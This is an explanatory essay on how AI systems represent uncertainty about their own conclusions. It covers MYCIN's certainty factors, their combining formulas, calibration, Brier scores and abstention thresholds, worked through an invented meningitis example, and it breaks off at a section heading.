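# How AI systems have represented their own ignorance, from expert systems to large language models

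## What it means for a machine to represent its own ignorance

Many AI systems give advice on matters where they can be wrong, such as which infection a patient has or when two countries signed a treaty. Such a system represents its ignorance if it can record how well supported each conclusion is and withhold conclusions with too little support. Researchers took up the problem in earnest in the 1970s with expert systems, which give advice in a narrow field by applying rules or probabilities obtained from human experts. The problem is pressing again because large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text, still sometimes produce confident, plausible falsehoods (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*).

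An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules of a field, and a separate program, the inference engine, which applies them to a case. Because the rules are separate from the engine, an expert can add or correct one without rewriting the program. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by the builders of MYCIN (a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections), gives the usual form of a rule: if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude that there is evidence that C is true. One of MYCIN's actual rules, which van Melle reproduces in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, is roughly that if the organism is gram-negative (a laboratory staining result), rod-shaped and able to live without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is bacteroides. The expert has to express any doubt about the rule through that one number.

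One invented hospital will serve as the example from here on. It admits 200 patients with fever, headache and a stiff neck, of whom 60 have tuberculous meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. The disease is hard to diagnose, and Boyles, Lynen and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, put mortality without treatment at close to 100%. The hospital has a rapid test of the spinal fluid, with these results:

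| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Test negative | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

### Four kinds of ignorance

Suppose that 45 of 50 patients who tested positive for a disease were ill. When the next patient tests positive, a program can report a 90% chance of disease, but it cannot tell whether this particular patient is ill. This uncertainty about an outcome is the mildest kind of ignorance, because everything in the program's knowledge base may be correct.

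The 90% figure may itself be unreliable. The usual 95% interval runs from about 79% to 96% when 45 of 50 patients are ill, and from about 60% to 98% when nine of ten are. A figure that an expert supplied from memory has no interval at all. Uncertainty about the right probability, as opposed to the outcome, is called second-order uncertainty. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter from the MYCIN project, acknowledges that the number on a rule also reflected how "flaky" the rule was. A strength of 0.2 could mean a weak link of which the expert was sure, or a link in which the expert had only 20% confidence. Some experts could have stated their doubt separately, but the program had no way to record it separately.

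A missing fact is a more ordinary form of ignorance, such as a test result that is not back yet or a sample that nobody took. The program may stop, ask for the fact, use a default value or continue without it. According to van Melle, MYCIN continued, ignoring a rule when the user could not supply the information that the rule needed.

An unmodelled possibility is one for which the system has no variable, rule or hypothesis. Boyles and colleagues point out that patients who appear to have tuberculous meningitis may instead have the cryptococcal (fungal), viral or bacterial form. If a program's knowledge base has no entry for the fungal form, the program cannot reach that diagnosis, whatever the user answers or further tests show.

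Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, gave a list that overlaps with this one: missing or erroneous data, missing or erroneous rules, and an inaccurate model. All of these are defects in the program's information, so the list leaves out outcomes that are themselves uncertain. He also observed that the programs of the time gave little guidance about the limits of their expertise. That expertise was narrow. INTERNIST, the broadest medical program he discusses, covered about 500 diagnoses, or some 30% of internal medicine, after more than ten years of work.

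The distinctions matter because any of the four situations can produce the same number. A program might print 0.3 for a patient because 30 in 100 such patients are ill, because an expert once guessed 0.3, because the decisive test has not been run, or because the true disease is not on its list. In the first case, the doctor has to act on the odds. In the other three, it would be better to collect more records, run the test, or call a colleague from another department, respectively. The doctor cannot tell from the number alone which case applies.

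### Evidence and odds

Before the test, the probability that a patient is ill is 60 in 200, or 0.3. This is the prior probability, and the probability after the result is the posterior. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 0.3 is odds of 0.3/0.7, or 3 to 7. In this form Bayes' theorem, which Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, sets out for clinicians, is a single multiplication:

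posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The test comes up positive in 45 of the 60 ill patients (0.75) and in 5 of the 140 others (about 0.036), so the ratio is 21. Multiplying the prior odds of 3/7 by 21 gives odds of 9 to 1, which correspond to a probability of 9/(1 + 9), or 0.9, as the table showed. A negative result has a ratio of about 0.26, which lowers the odds to 1 to 9 and the probability to 0.1. The ratio already accounts for false alarms, so erroneous data of this sort do no harm as long as someone has measured how often they occur.

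At a hospital where only 3 in 100 such patients have the disease, a positive result on the same test gives odds of 3/97 × 21, or about 0.65, which is a probability of 39%, because the prior is lower. The ratio may also vary somewhat between hospitals. Habibzadeh cites a review of 416 studies in which tests tended to give more false positives among healthy people where the disease was more common.

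A second finding, present in 60% of the ill and 20% of the others, has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying again gives odds of 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%. This step is valid only if the two findings are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether a patient has the disease, learning one finding doesn't change the probability of the other. The findings may still be correlated across all 200 patients, because the disease tends to produce both.

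Conditional independence fails badly when the second finding comes from running the same sample through the same machine again. A contaminated sample will probably test positive both times, so the repeat adds almost nothing and the correct probability stays near 90%. A program that multiplies by 21 a second time gets odds of 189 to 1, or 99.5%, and is overconfident because it has counted one piece of evidence twice. Without any such assumption, however, a program would need a separate probability for every combination of findings under each hypothesis, and twenty yes-or-no findings can combine in more than a million ways.

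### Judging the numbers

Comparing two programs on the 200 patients helps show how to judge a program's probabilities. Program A ignores the test and gives every patient a probability of 0.3. Program B uses the test, giving 0.9 to the 50 patients who tested positive and 0.1 to the 150 who tested negative.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency. Among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, for example, 10 in 100 have or develop the condition (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*). Both programs meet this standard exactly. Of the 200 patients to whom Program A gives 0.3, 60 are ill; Program B's two groups contain 45 ill out of 50 and 15 ill out of 150. Yet Program A is useless to a doctor because it gives no information about any particular patient. Van Calster and colleagues also define a stricter standard, strong calibration, which requires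 agreement for every possible combination of the patient's characteristics. Program A would fail it, because patients with a positive test are ill 90% of the time. Van Calster and colleagues regard strong calibration as utopian for real models.

Program A lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to true claims than to false ones. A common measure is the c statistic, which is how often a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher probability of illness than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. Program A scores 0.5, the same as chance, and Program B scores about 0.86. Discrimination depends only on how the probabilities are ranked, not on their size. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a model for ovarian cancer in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. If all the model's probabilities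 were divided by 100, even a woman at extreme risk would appear safe, but the discrimination score would not change.

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, with 1 for ill and 0 for not ill, and lower is better. Program A misses by 0.7 on 60 patients and by 0.3 on 140:

(60 × 0.49 + 140 × 0.09) / 200 = 0.21

Program B misses by 0.1 on 180 patients and by 0.9 on the 20 whose test misled it:

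(180 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81) / 200 = 0.09

Dividing Program B's probabilities by 100 would raise its score to about 0.30, which is worse than Program A's. A program also cannot improve its expected score by reporting anything other than the true chance. If the true chance is p and the program reports q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p.

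Program B is an unusually favorable example. Its Brier score is 57% lower than that of a program that predicts the base rate for everyone. In *Early Risk Stratification for 30-Day Mortality After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, the trained model scores 0.186 and the base-rate guess about 0.22, an improvement of 15%.

Calibration can matter more than a small edge in discrimination. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a comparison of two models that predict the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, using data from two million British patients. The models discriminated almost equally well, with c statistics of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham model, but the Framingham model overestimated risk. At a treatment threshold of 20% predicted risk, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 would have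 selected 110.

Calibration also holds only for the population in which someone has checked it. If Program B moved unchanged to the hospital where the disease is rare, it would still give 0.9 to patients with a positive test, but only 39% of them would be ill.

### When to answer

A program may have to commit itself to "ill" or "not ill", or else abstain and pass the patient to a doctor. Let a right answer score 1, a wrong answer −c, and "I don't know" 0. If the program's confidence in its best answer is p, and that confidence is accurate, then answering has an expected score of

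p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + c) > c, that is, when

p > c/(1 + c)

With c = 3 the threshold is 0.75. With c = 0 it is zero, and guessing always pays if there is any chance of being right. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the optimal rule for rejecting doubtful cases to a 1970 paper by Chow. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same rule in reverse, choosing a threshold t and setting the penalty at t/(1 − t). (For t = 0.75 their preprint prints a penalty of 2; the correct value, as Moon notes, is 3.)

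At c = 3, Program B should always answer, because it is 90% confident in every answer. It gets 180 right and 20 wrong, scoring 180 − 60 = 120. Program A is only 70% confident in its best answer, "not ill", so it should always abstain and score 0. If it always answered, it would score −40. At c = 0, Program A scores 140 by answering "not ill" for everyone, including the 60 patients with a deadly infection.

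In real decisions, the two kinds of mistake seldom carry the same penalty. For the ovarian cancer model, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues discuss a threshold of a 10% chance of malignancy for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated (c = 1/9 in the algebra above). The threshold also depends on the patient. Boyles and colleagues report a study of adults with HIV and suspected tuberculous meningitis in which clinicians would start treatment at a probability of about 51% for a very stable patient and at practically any probability for a very unstable one. Program B's 0.1 would justify waiting with the stable patient but wouldn't change the decision to treat the unstable one.

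All this assumes that p is accurate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that its scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model estimates its chance of success accurately. At the hospital where the disease is rare, Program B would still answer "ill" with a stated confidence of 0.9 after each positive test, and lose about 1.4 points each time.

A possibility missing from the model is harder to catch. Suppose a program has entries only for tuberculous and bacterial meningitis, starts with even odds, and receives a patient with the fungal form. If the patient's findings occur in 1 of 1,000 bacterial cases and 1 of 10,000 tuberculous ones, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favour of bacterial meningitis. The program therefore reports bacterial meningitis at 91%, well above the threshold. Findings so rare in both diseases ought to suggest a third, but the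 program uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, which doesn't show how small both are. Can better engineering close such gaps between what a machine reports and what it has grounds for, or are some of them unavoidable in principle?

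## Certainty factors: how MYCIN attached numbers to expert rules

The likelihood ratio of 21 in the hospital example came from counting patients, and doctors had been building diagnostic programs on such counts for about ten years before MYCIN. *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (Warner, Toronto and colleagues, 1961) applied conditional probability to congenital heart disease. The program recorded how often each sign, symptom and electrocardiogram finding occurred with each heart defect, and used these frequencies to calculate the probability of every defect on its list from a patient's findings. *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease* (Warner, Toronto and Veasy, 1964) found the program as accurate as an experienced specialist.

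A surgical unit in Leeds had a more striking success with a Bayesian program. *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) compared the program with the hospital's doctors on 304 patients with sudden abdominal pain. The program reached the right diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a later trial of the approach in eight centres, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The doctors' initial diagnoses were right 45.6% of the time before the computers were introduced and 65.3% afterwards, though a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the computer's probabilities.

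The Leeds program chose among only a handful of common causes of pain, and the team could count past patients with each one. MYCIN had a list of 120 possible organisms.

### Why the builders set Bayes aside

DENDRAL, the Stanford group's earlier program, worked out the structure of chemical compounds from rules that either applied or did not, so it had not needed to handle doubt. But the infection specialists who supplied MYCIN's first rules said that an observation "suggests" or "lends credence to" a conclusion, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. The builders therefore planned to put a probability between 0 and 1 on each rule, and they turned to Bayes' theorem to combine the numbers.

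The first obstacle to a Bayesian program was the number of probabilities it needed. Even if the findings were conditionally independent, a program for 120 organisms and only twenty yes-or-no findings would need 2,400 conditional probabilities. Nobody had collected such figures for infections. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the project's book, says that the builders could not get as many separate numbers from their experts as a Bayesian calculation would have required. Assuming conditional independence would have kept the number down, but the assumption was doubtful because many medical findings overlap. A high fever and a high white cell count, for example, both indicate how severe an infection is.

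*A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine* (Shortliffe and Buchanan, 1975; reprinted in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) describes another objection, which came from the experts' reaction to the numbers. One MYCIN rule concludes, with strength 0.7, that an organism is streptococcus if it is gram-positive and round and grows in chains. An expert would accept the 0.7 but not that the same findings gave support of 0.3 to the conclusion that the organism was something else. In probability theory the two statements are equivalent, because the probabilities of a hypothesis and its negation add up to 1.

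The hospital example shows why the expert has a point. A positive test raises the probability of tuberculous meningitis from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowers the probability of "not ill" from 0.7 to 0.1. The test is therefore evidence against the patient being well, even though that probability is still above zero. The expert was thinking of how much the evidence changed belief, while the probability gives the resulting belief. Probability theory can express both, and the likelihood ratio is one measure of the change. But the builders decided to have the experts estimate the change directly, without first stating their initial belief.

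### The definition

The 1975 model starts with two quantities. If evidence e raises the probability of a hypothesis h from P(h) to P(h|e), the measure of belief, MB, is the share of the remaining distance to certainty that the evidence covers:

MB = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

If the evidence lowers the probability, the measure of disbelief, MD, is the share of the original probability that it removes:

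MD = (P(h) − P(h|e)) / P(h)

A single piece of evidence cannot do both, so one of the two is always zero. The certainty factor (CF) is the difference:

CF = MB − MD

The hospital's positive test raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9, which is 0.6 of a possible 0.7, so its CF is about 0.86. A negative result lowers it from 0.3 to 0.1, which is 0.2 of a possible 0.3, so its CF is about −0.67. A CF of 1 means the hypothesis is certain, and a CF of −1 means the evidence has ruled it out. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, explains that a CF of 0 can mean either that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against the hypothesis balances.

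On this scale, support of 0.7 for streptococcus counts as −0.7 for "not streptococcus", instead of the 0.3 that probability would assign. MYCIN used this symmetry to store each yes-or-no fact as a single CF for "yes", where −0.9 meant strong support for "no".

MYCIN's builders did not collect the probabilities in these formulas. They asked the experts, in effect, how much more strongly they believed the conclusion after learning the premises than before. An expert could easily mistake this for a question about the final probability. The mistake matters little when the starting probability is small, since a rise from 0.01 to 0.7 gives a CF of 0.697, but a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 gives a CF of only 0.4. The builders defended ignoring starting probabilities by arguing that, with many competing hypotheses and no information, each one starts low. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges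 that this is reasonable for the identity of an organism but not for a yes-or-no question, where one of the two answers must start at 0.5 or above.

### Working through a case

Facts in MYCIN carried certainty factors as well as rules. The opening instructions in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* provide for users who are not certain of an answer, and a doctor could type something like "Yes (0.7)". In an example of Shortliffe's, the program holds these facts about an organism:

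- it is gram-negative (1.0)
- it is rod-shaped (0.8)
- it is aerobic, meaning that it grows in oxygen (0.6)

One rule concludes from these three conditions, with strength 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria. For conditions joined by "and", MYCIN takes the lowest CF, here 0.6. For conditions joined by "or", it takes the highest. It then multiplies the result by the strength of the rule:

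0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

If another rule uses this conclusion as a premise, the 0.48 carries into that rule, so belief shrinks at each uncertain step in a chain. Taking the minimum has the odd effect that extra doubtful conditions don't lower the result unless they are less certain than the weakest one already there. If the stain had also had a certainty of only 0.6, the answer would still be 0.48.

Suppose now that a second rule, invented for this example, supports the same conclusion with a CF of 0.4. For two positive CFs, x and y, the formula is:

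x + y(1 − x)

This gives 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.52, or 0.688. The second rule closes 40% of the remaining gap to certainty. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never exceeds 1. Two negative CFs combine in the same way with the signs reversed.

An invented third rule, with a CF of −0.3, counts against the conclusion. The original MYCIN totaled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first, so the final CF would be 0.688 − 0.3 = 0.388.

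The result can depend on how an expert writes down the same knowledge. Suppose any one of three findings suggests a disease with strength 0.5, and a patient certainly has all three. If the expert writes a single rule with the findings joined by "or", the program takes the highest CF among them, which is 1, and concludes the disease with a CF of 0.5. If the expert writes three separate rules, as the project encouraged, they combine to give 0.875. If the rules held with certainty, the two versions would be logically equivalent. MYCIN's builders knew of the discrepancy but doubted that it would matter much in practice.

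### The 0.2 cutoff

A condition in a rule counted as true only if its CF was above 0.2. In the example above, if the CF for "aerobic" had been 0.21, the rule would have added 0.168 to the support for Enterobacteriaceae, but at 0.20 it would have added nothing.

The 1975 theory did not include the cutoff. MYCIN worked backward from a possible conclusion, looking for rules that could establish it and asking the doctor for the facts those rules needed. Without a cutoff, slight support for a rule's first condition would have led the program to ask about the second and third, with little to gain. Jerold Wallis, a later member of the group, extended the idea to chains of rules. If a fact leads to a diagnosis only through rules of strength 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, the diagnosis gets a CF of only 0.196 even when the fact is certain, so a program can skip the questions that would establish the fact. The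 cutoff also kept MYCIN from recommending treatment for nearly every disease, since a sick patient shows a little evidence of almost all of them. Shortliffe wrote that he and his colleagues had chosen the value empirically; *Major Lessons from This Work* calls it arbitrary.

MYCIN also used the CF to record, crudely, its own ignorance. It classed a fact such as the identity of an organism as known if the best-supported value had a CF above 0.2, and as not known otherwise. A separate test checked whether the fact was definite, with a CF of 1. Rules could use the results of these tests as premises. For example, one version of the Enterobacteriaceae rule has as its first condition that the identity of the organism is not known with certainty. MYCIN could therefore draw conclusions from the state of its own information as well as from facts about the patient. But "not known" did not distinguish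 between having no evidence, weak evidence, and strong but conflicting evidence.

### Why van Melle changed the formula

Conflicting evidence exposed a fault in the subtraction. Suppose eight or nine rules support a hypothesis, with CFs between 0.4 and 0.8. Together they bring the measure of belief to about 0.999. Then a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 applies:

0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199

This is just below the cutoff, so one contrary rule has turned a near-certainty into something MYCIN treats as not known. This happens because the total for each side cannot exceed 1. After the first few supporting rules, the others can add almost nothing, while the first contrary rule counts at full strength. The builders report in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that this sometimes led the program to incorrect conclusions.

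Bill van Melle's solution was to divide the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two strengths. When a positive x meets a negative CF of strength y, the new formula gives:

(x − y) / (1 − min(x, y))

The example now comes to 0.199/0.2, or just over 0.99. When support is the stronger side, the formula equals 1 − (1 − x)/(1 − y), so a supporting rule of strength 0.8 multiplies the remaining distance to certainty by 0.2, and a contrary rule of strength 0.8 divides it by 0.2. One contrary rule therefore cancels only one supporting rule of equal strength, and the other seven or eight keep their effect. When the evidence is more evenly matched, the result is weaker, and 0.55 against 0.5 gives 0.1. In the worked case, 0.688 against 0.3 gives about 0.55 instead of 0.388.

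The revision also saved memory and computing time, because the program stored one running CF for each hypothesis instead of two totals, and updated it as each rule applied. But the two totals had been the only record of whether a CF near zero came from a lack of evidence or from conflicting evidence. Without them, the program stored a CF of zero both for a hypothesis with 0.9 on each side and for one with no evidence, and could not tell the two apart.

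From about 1977 the new formula was part of every system built with EMYCIN, MYCIN's inference engine without its medical knowledge. Certainty factors thus reached fields in which nobody had tested them. In a later commentary on the project, Wyatt credits the wide release of EMYCIN with encouraging universities and companies to experiment with expert systems in the early 1980s.

### What the number measured

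Some of MYCIN's certainty factors (CFs) were close to statistics. The rules linking the cause of meningitis to a patient's age, for example, drew on published studies of how common each cause is. Most CFs also included a judgment about consequences. One rule suggested treating a burned patient for *Pseudomonas* and left out several other bacteria that can infect burns. The experts had given *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor who saw a high CF for *Pseudomonas* could not tell whether it was likely or just too dangerous to ignore.

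Some rules raised the CF of a conclusion that MYCIN had already reached. For example, if the program was already considering *Pseudomonas*, a particular kind of skin lesion would raise the CF for *Pseudomonas*. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that MYCIN's builders eventually decided CFs were better thought of as measures of importance than as measures of probability or belief. In principle, they would have preferred to keep probability and cost separate, but the experts were unwilling or unable to be that precise. The CF also included the expert's doubt about the rule itself, so it combined at least three things, probability, cost and doubt about the rule, that could not be separated afterward.

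This makes calibration impossible to check, because counting outcomes cannot confirm or refute a 0.6 that includes an unstated allowance for danger. The previous section described choosing a threshold by weighing the harms of the two possible mistakes. That method also fails here, because the number already includes some of those harms, and they would be counted twice.

The project's members disagreed about what the numbers meant. By February 1976 Victor Yu, the physician writing the rules for meningitis, had begun to use very small CFs in steps of 0.05. He wanted many weak clinical clues to add up, as they do when a doctor decides to treat for an organism without laboratory proof. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* includes the week of e-mails that followed.

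The cutoff made these small steps matter. Rules of 0.15 and 0.05 combine to 0.1925, and MYCIN ignores the conclusion, but raising the 0.05 to 0.10 gives 0.235, and MYCIN acts on it. Carli Scott reported to the group that Yu had adjusted his numbers while developing a scale that suited the cutoff and the combining formula. Scott said he now assigned each number by the scale and did not change it if he disliked the program's performance.

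Bill Clancey was not satisfied, because he did not see how a rule with a CF of 0.2 or less could be evidence of anything if such a CF meant "not known". Nor did he see how evidence too weak to support a conclusion could be definite enough to sort into 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Jan Aikins doubted that medical science was exact enough for such distinctions, and warned that specialists elsewhere would disagree with the numbers if they were strictly defined. Yu thought this was a reason to define them. The program dealt with human lives, he argued, so the group needed to know if a doctor on the East Coast had data against one of his numbers. Bruce Buchanan had no doubt that the rules worked, but he did not want Yu to depend on a combining formula that the group hoped to replace.

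By early March, Clancey had concluded that the trouble lay with rules in general and not with Yu's small numbers. To work it out, he had written three rules about whether to carry an umbrella:

- if the forecast gives a 20% chance of rain, expect rain (0.1)
- if it is summer, expect rain (−0.9)
- if there are many clouds, expect rain (0.1)

When all three conditions held, the original formula gave −0.71, strong evidence against rain. Clancey's judgment was 0.5 in favor, because he considered clouds and a forecast of rain much stronger evidence in summer, when he expected neither, than in winter, when both were common. Van Melle's revision would have given a worse answer, about −0.88. No formula that uses only the three numbers can account for what Clancey knew about the combination of conditions.

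Clancey had assumed that MYCIN's rules were modular, meaning that a rule could be applied whatever else was known and however its premise was established. His rules looked modular because each was a complete sentence with its own number. He now proposed that experts write a single rule for any combination of findings that was stronger or weaker evidence than its parts suggested. Shortliffe had already asked in his thesis for dependent evidence to be put into single rules, and Clancey admitted that he had read this several times without appreciating the point. But the number of possible combinations soon exceeds what any expert can write down, which is the problem that certainty factors were supposed to avoid.

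### Rounding the numbers

Did the exact values affect MYCIN's advice? Clancey had reasons to expect that they would not matter much. Chains of rules in MYCIN were short, premises often held with a CF of 1, and for most questions only one rule reached a conclusion, so the combining formula seldom came into play. In 1979 he and Greg Cooper tested this on ten meningitis cases. They rounded the CF of every rule to a coarser scale, ran the cases again, and compared the resulting lists of organisms and the recommended drugs with the originals. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the results, where the cases in the last column are among those in the column before it:

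| Values left between 0 and 1 | Same organisms and therapy | Different organisms | Different therapy as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (steps of 0.1) | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 (steps of 0.2) | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (steps of 0.25) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 (steps of 0.33) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 (0, 0.5 and 1) | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The first row bears on the 1976 argument. A scale with steps of 0.1 cannot represent Yu's distinction between 0.05 and 0.10, yet nine of the ten lists of organisms stayed the same and no therapy changed. Apart from rules that held by definition, the most common strengths in MYCIN were 0.8 and 0.2. On the last row's scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, these round to 1 and 0, so many "strongly suggestive" rules became certain and many weak ones had no effect. Nine of the ten lists changed, but, more surprisingly, seven of the ten therapies did not.

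The builders' explanation is that one drug works against many organisms, so the program can be wrong about the organism and still recommend the right drug. They concluded that four or five degrees of strength were enough for MYCIN's field. But the test used only ten cases, and rounding introduces only one kind of error. It changes each number slightly but not the rules or the combining formula, so two rules that count the same evidence twice will still do so. A program that had to name the single most likely organism would have been more vulnerable to errors in the numbers, and the builders themselves doubted that the organism with the highest CF would reliably be the most likely one.

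### The blinded evaluation

The same ten cases come from the best-known test of MYCIN's advice, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). An earlier study of blood infections had been hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the program. For the new study, a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The ten had to include at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three viral cases.

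MYCIN prescribed treatment from the same written summaries as eight people at Stanford: five infectious disease faculty members, a research fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student. The treatment each patient had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the management of meningitis, judged the prescriptions in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. Each specialist rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. With ten cases and eight judges, every prescriber received 80 ratings.

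| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable | Cases acceptable to a majority of judges | Cases in which a treatable organism went untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five faculty members | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
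| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received 52 favorable ratings and the best faculty member received 50, a difference too small to show that MYCIN was better. The statistical test that Yu and colleagues report shows only that the ten prescribers were not all equal. The results do support their more modest conclusion that MYCIN compared favorably with Stanford's specialists on these cases. MYCIN also avoided overprescribing, which had kept the county hospital's doctors from missing anything. Those doctors gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of the eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Prescribers left a treatable organism untreated seven times, including five times in a patient with tuberculous meningitis.

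Yu and colleagues evaluated MYCIN's treatment advice. The judges saw the recommended drugs without certainty factors (CFs), and nobody checked whether conclusions with a CF of 0.8 were right more often than conclusions with a CF of 0.4. MYCIN could score well as long as the important organisms were anywhere among its leading candidates and the drugs covered them. *Major Lessons from This Work*, by MYCIN's builders, claims little more than this for the numbers. It says that CFs sorted hypotheses into rough groups of high, medium, low and no support, and that the ranking within a group was too subjective to take precisely.

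The study also included only meningitis cases, so it could not show how MYCIN would handle a patient whose illness its rules did not cover. No one tested the program on hospital wards, although its builders had intended to, and they stopped work on its knowledge base in 1978.

In January 1976, a month before the argument over Yu's numbers, Shortliffe wrote a memo describing five alternatives to the certainty factor model. He urged the group to seriously consider one that would have included the prior probability of each hypothesis in the calculation. The group never implemented it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN was already making such good decisions without it.

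## Why certainty factors failed as a way of combining evidence

Shortliffe's memo of January 1976 was an internal document, but several of its points soon appeared in print. J. Barclay Adams, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, thought MYCIN highly promising and wanted to know what its certainty factors (CFs) meant. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams (1976) accepted the original definition of CFs and compared MYCIN's formulas with the laws of probability. Adams found that much of the model was ordinary probability theory with strong independence assumptions that Shortliffe and Buchanan had not stated.

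### Ranking and consistency

MYCIN used CFs to rank hypotheses, and Adams showed that the ranking can come out backwards. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. (A patient may have both, so the probabilities need not add up to 1.) The CFs are:

(0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5

(0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75

The less probable disease gets the higher CF because a CF measures the change in belief, not the resulting belief. Ranking hypotheses by CF gives the same order as ranking them by probability if they all start out equally probable. MYCIN's builders had assumed that organisms start out roughly equally probable, though some cause far more infections than others.

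The independence assumptions also limit which certainty factors an expert can consistently assign. On Adams's reading, MYCIN's formulas require two findings to be independent both among all patients and among those with the disease. Each finding then multiplies the probability of the disease by its own factor, and the result cannot exceed 1. In his example, the disease starts at a probability of 1/11, and a finding with a CF of 0.7 raises it to 8/11, a factor of 8. A second supporting finding can therefore have a factor of at most 11/8. On its own, it could raise the probability only from 1/11 to 1/8, a CF of 0.0375 (Adams prints 0.035). An expert who gave the second finding a CF of 0.4 would unknowingly contradict the CF given to the first.

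The same limit would rule out the hospital example. The positive test triples the probability of tuberculous meningitis, from 0.3 to 0.9, so a second finding used alone could raise it from 0.3 to no more than 0.33. But the second finding in the example has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability to 0.56. The conflict arises because the limit assumes that the findings are independent across the whole hospital, whereas two good signs of one disease tend to turn up in the same patients. Adams noted that most people in the field avoided assuming such independence.

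Shortliffe described a related problem in a memo excerpted in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. The CFs that a single finding gives to mutually exclusive hypotheses should not add up to more than 1, but he wrote that MYCIN's rules often broke this limit.

The formulas for "and" and "or" also hide assumptions. Two different identities for the same organism cannot both be true, yet if each has a CF of 0.4, their combination under "and" also gets 0.4. Henrion (1986), in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, explains that taking the minimum amounts to assuming the greatest possible overlap. If two conditions each have a probability of 0.6, the chance that both hold is 0.6 when they always occur together, 0.36 when they are independent, and as low as 0.2 when they overlap as little as possible. Henrion argued that schemes of this sort made assumptions about dependence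 without providing a way to state them, although some researchers claimed that they avoided such assumptions.

### When the order of the evidence matters

Ten years after Adams, David Heckerman of Stanford found that the original definition did not even give a single answer. Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, considered a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.4 and two findings, one with a CF of 0.7 and the other with a CF of −0.5. By the definition, the supporting finding covers 70% of the remaining distance to certainty, and the contrary one removes half of whatever probability there is:

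supporting finding first: 0.4 → 0.82 → 0.41

contrary finding first: 0.4 → 0.2 → 0.76

Depending on their order, the same two facts leave the hypothesis either about as probable as it was at the start or nearly twice as probable. This happens because the definition measures positive evidence relative to the probability's distance from 1 and negative evidence relative to its distance from 0, and each finding changes both distances for the next.

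MYCIN's combining formulas gave the same answer whatever the order of the rules. The original subtraction gives a CF of 0.2, and van Melle's revision gives 0.4. With a prior of 0.4, these would mean probabilities of 0.52 and 0.64. Neither matches the probability that the definition gives in either order, so the definition and the formulas could not both be right.

### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

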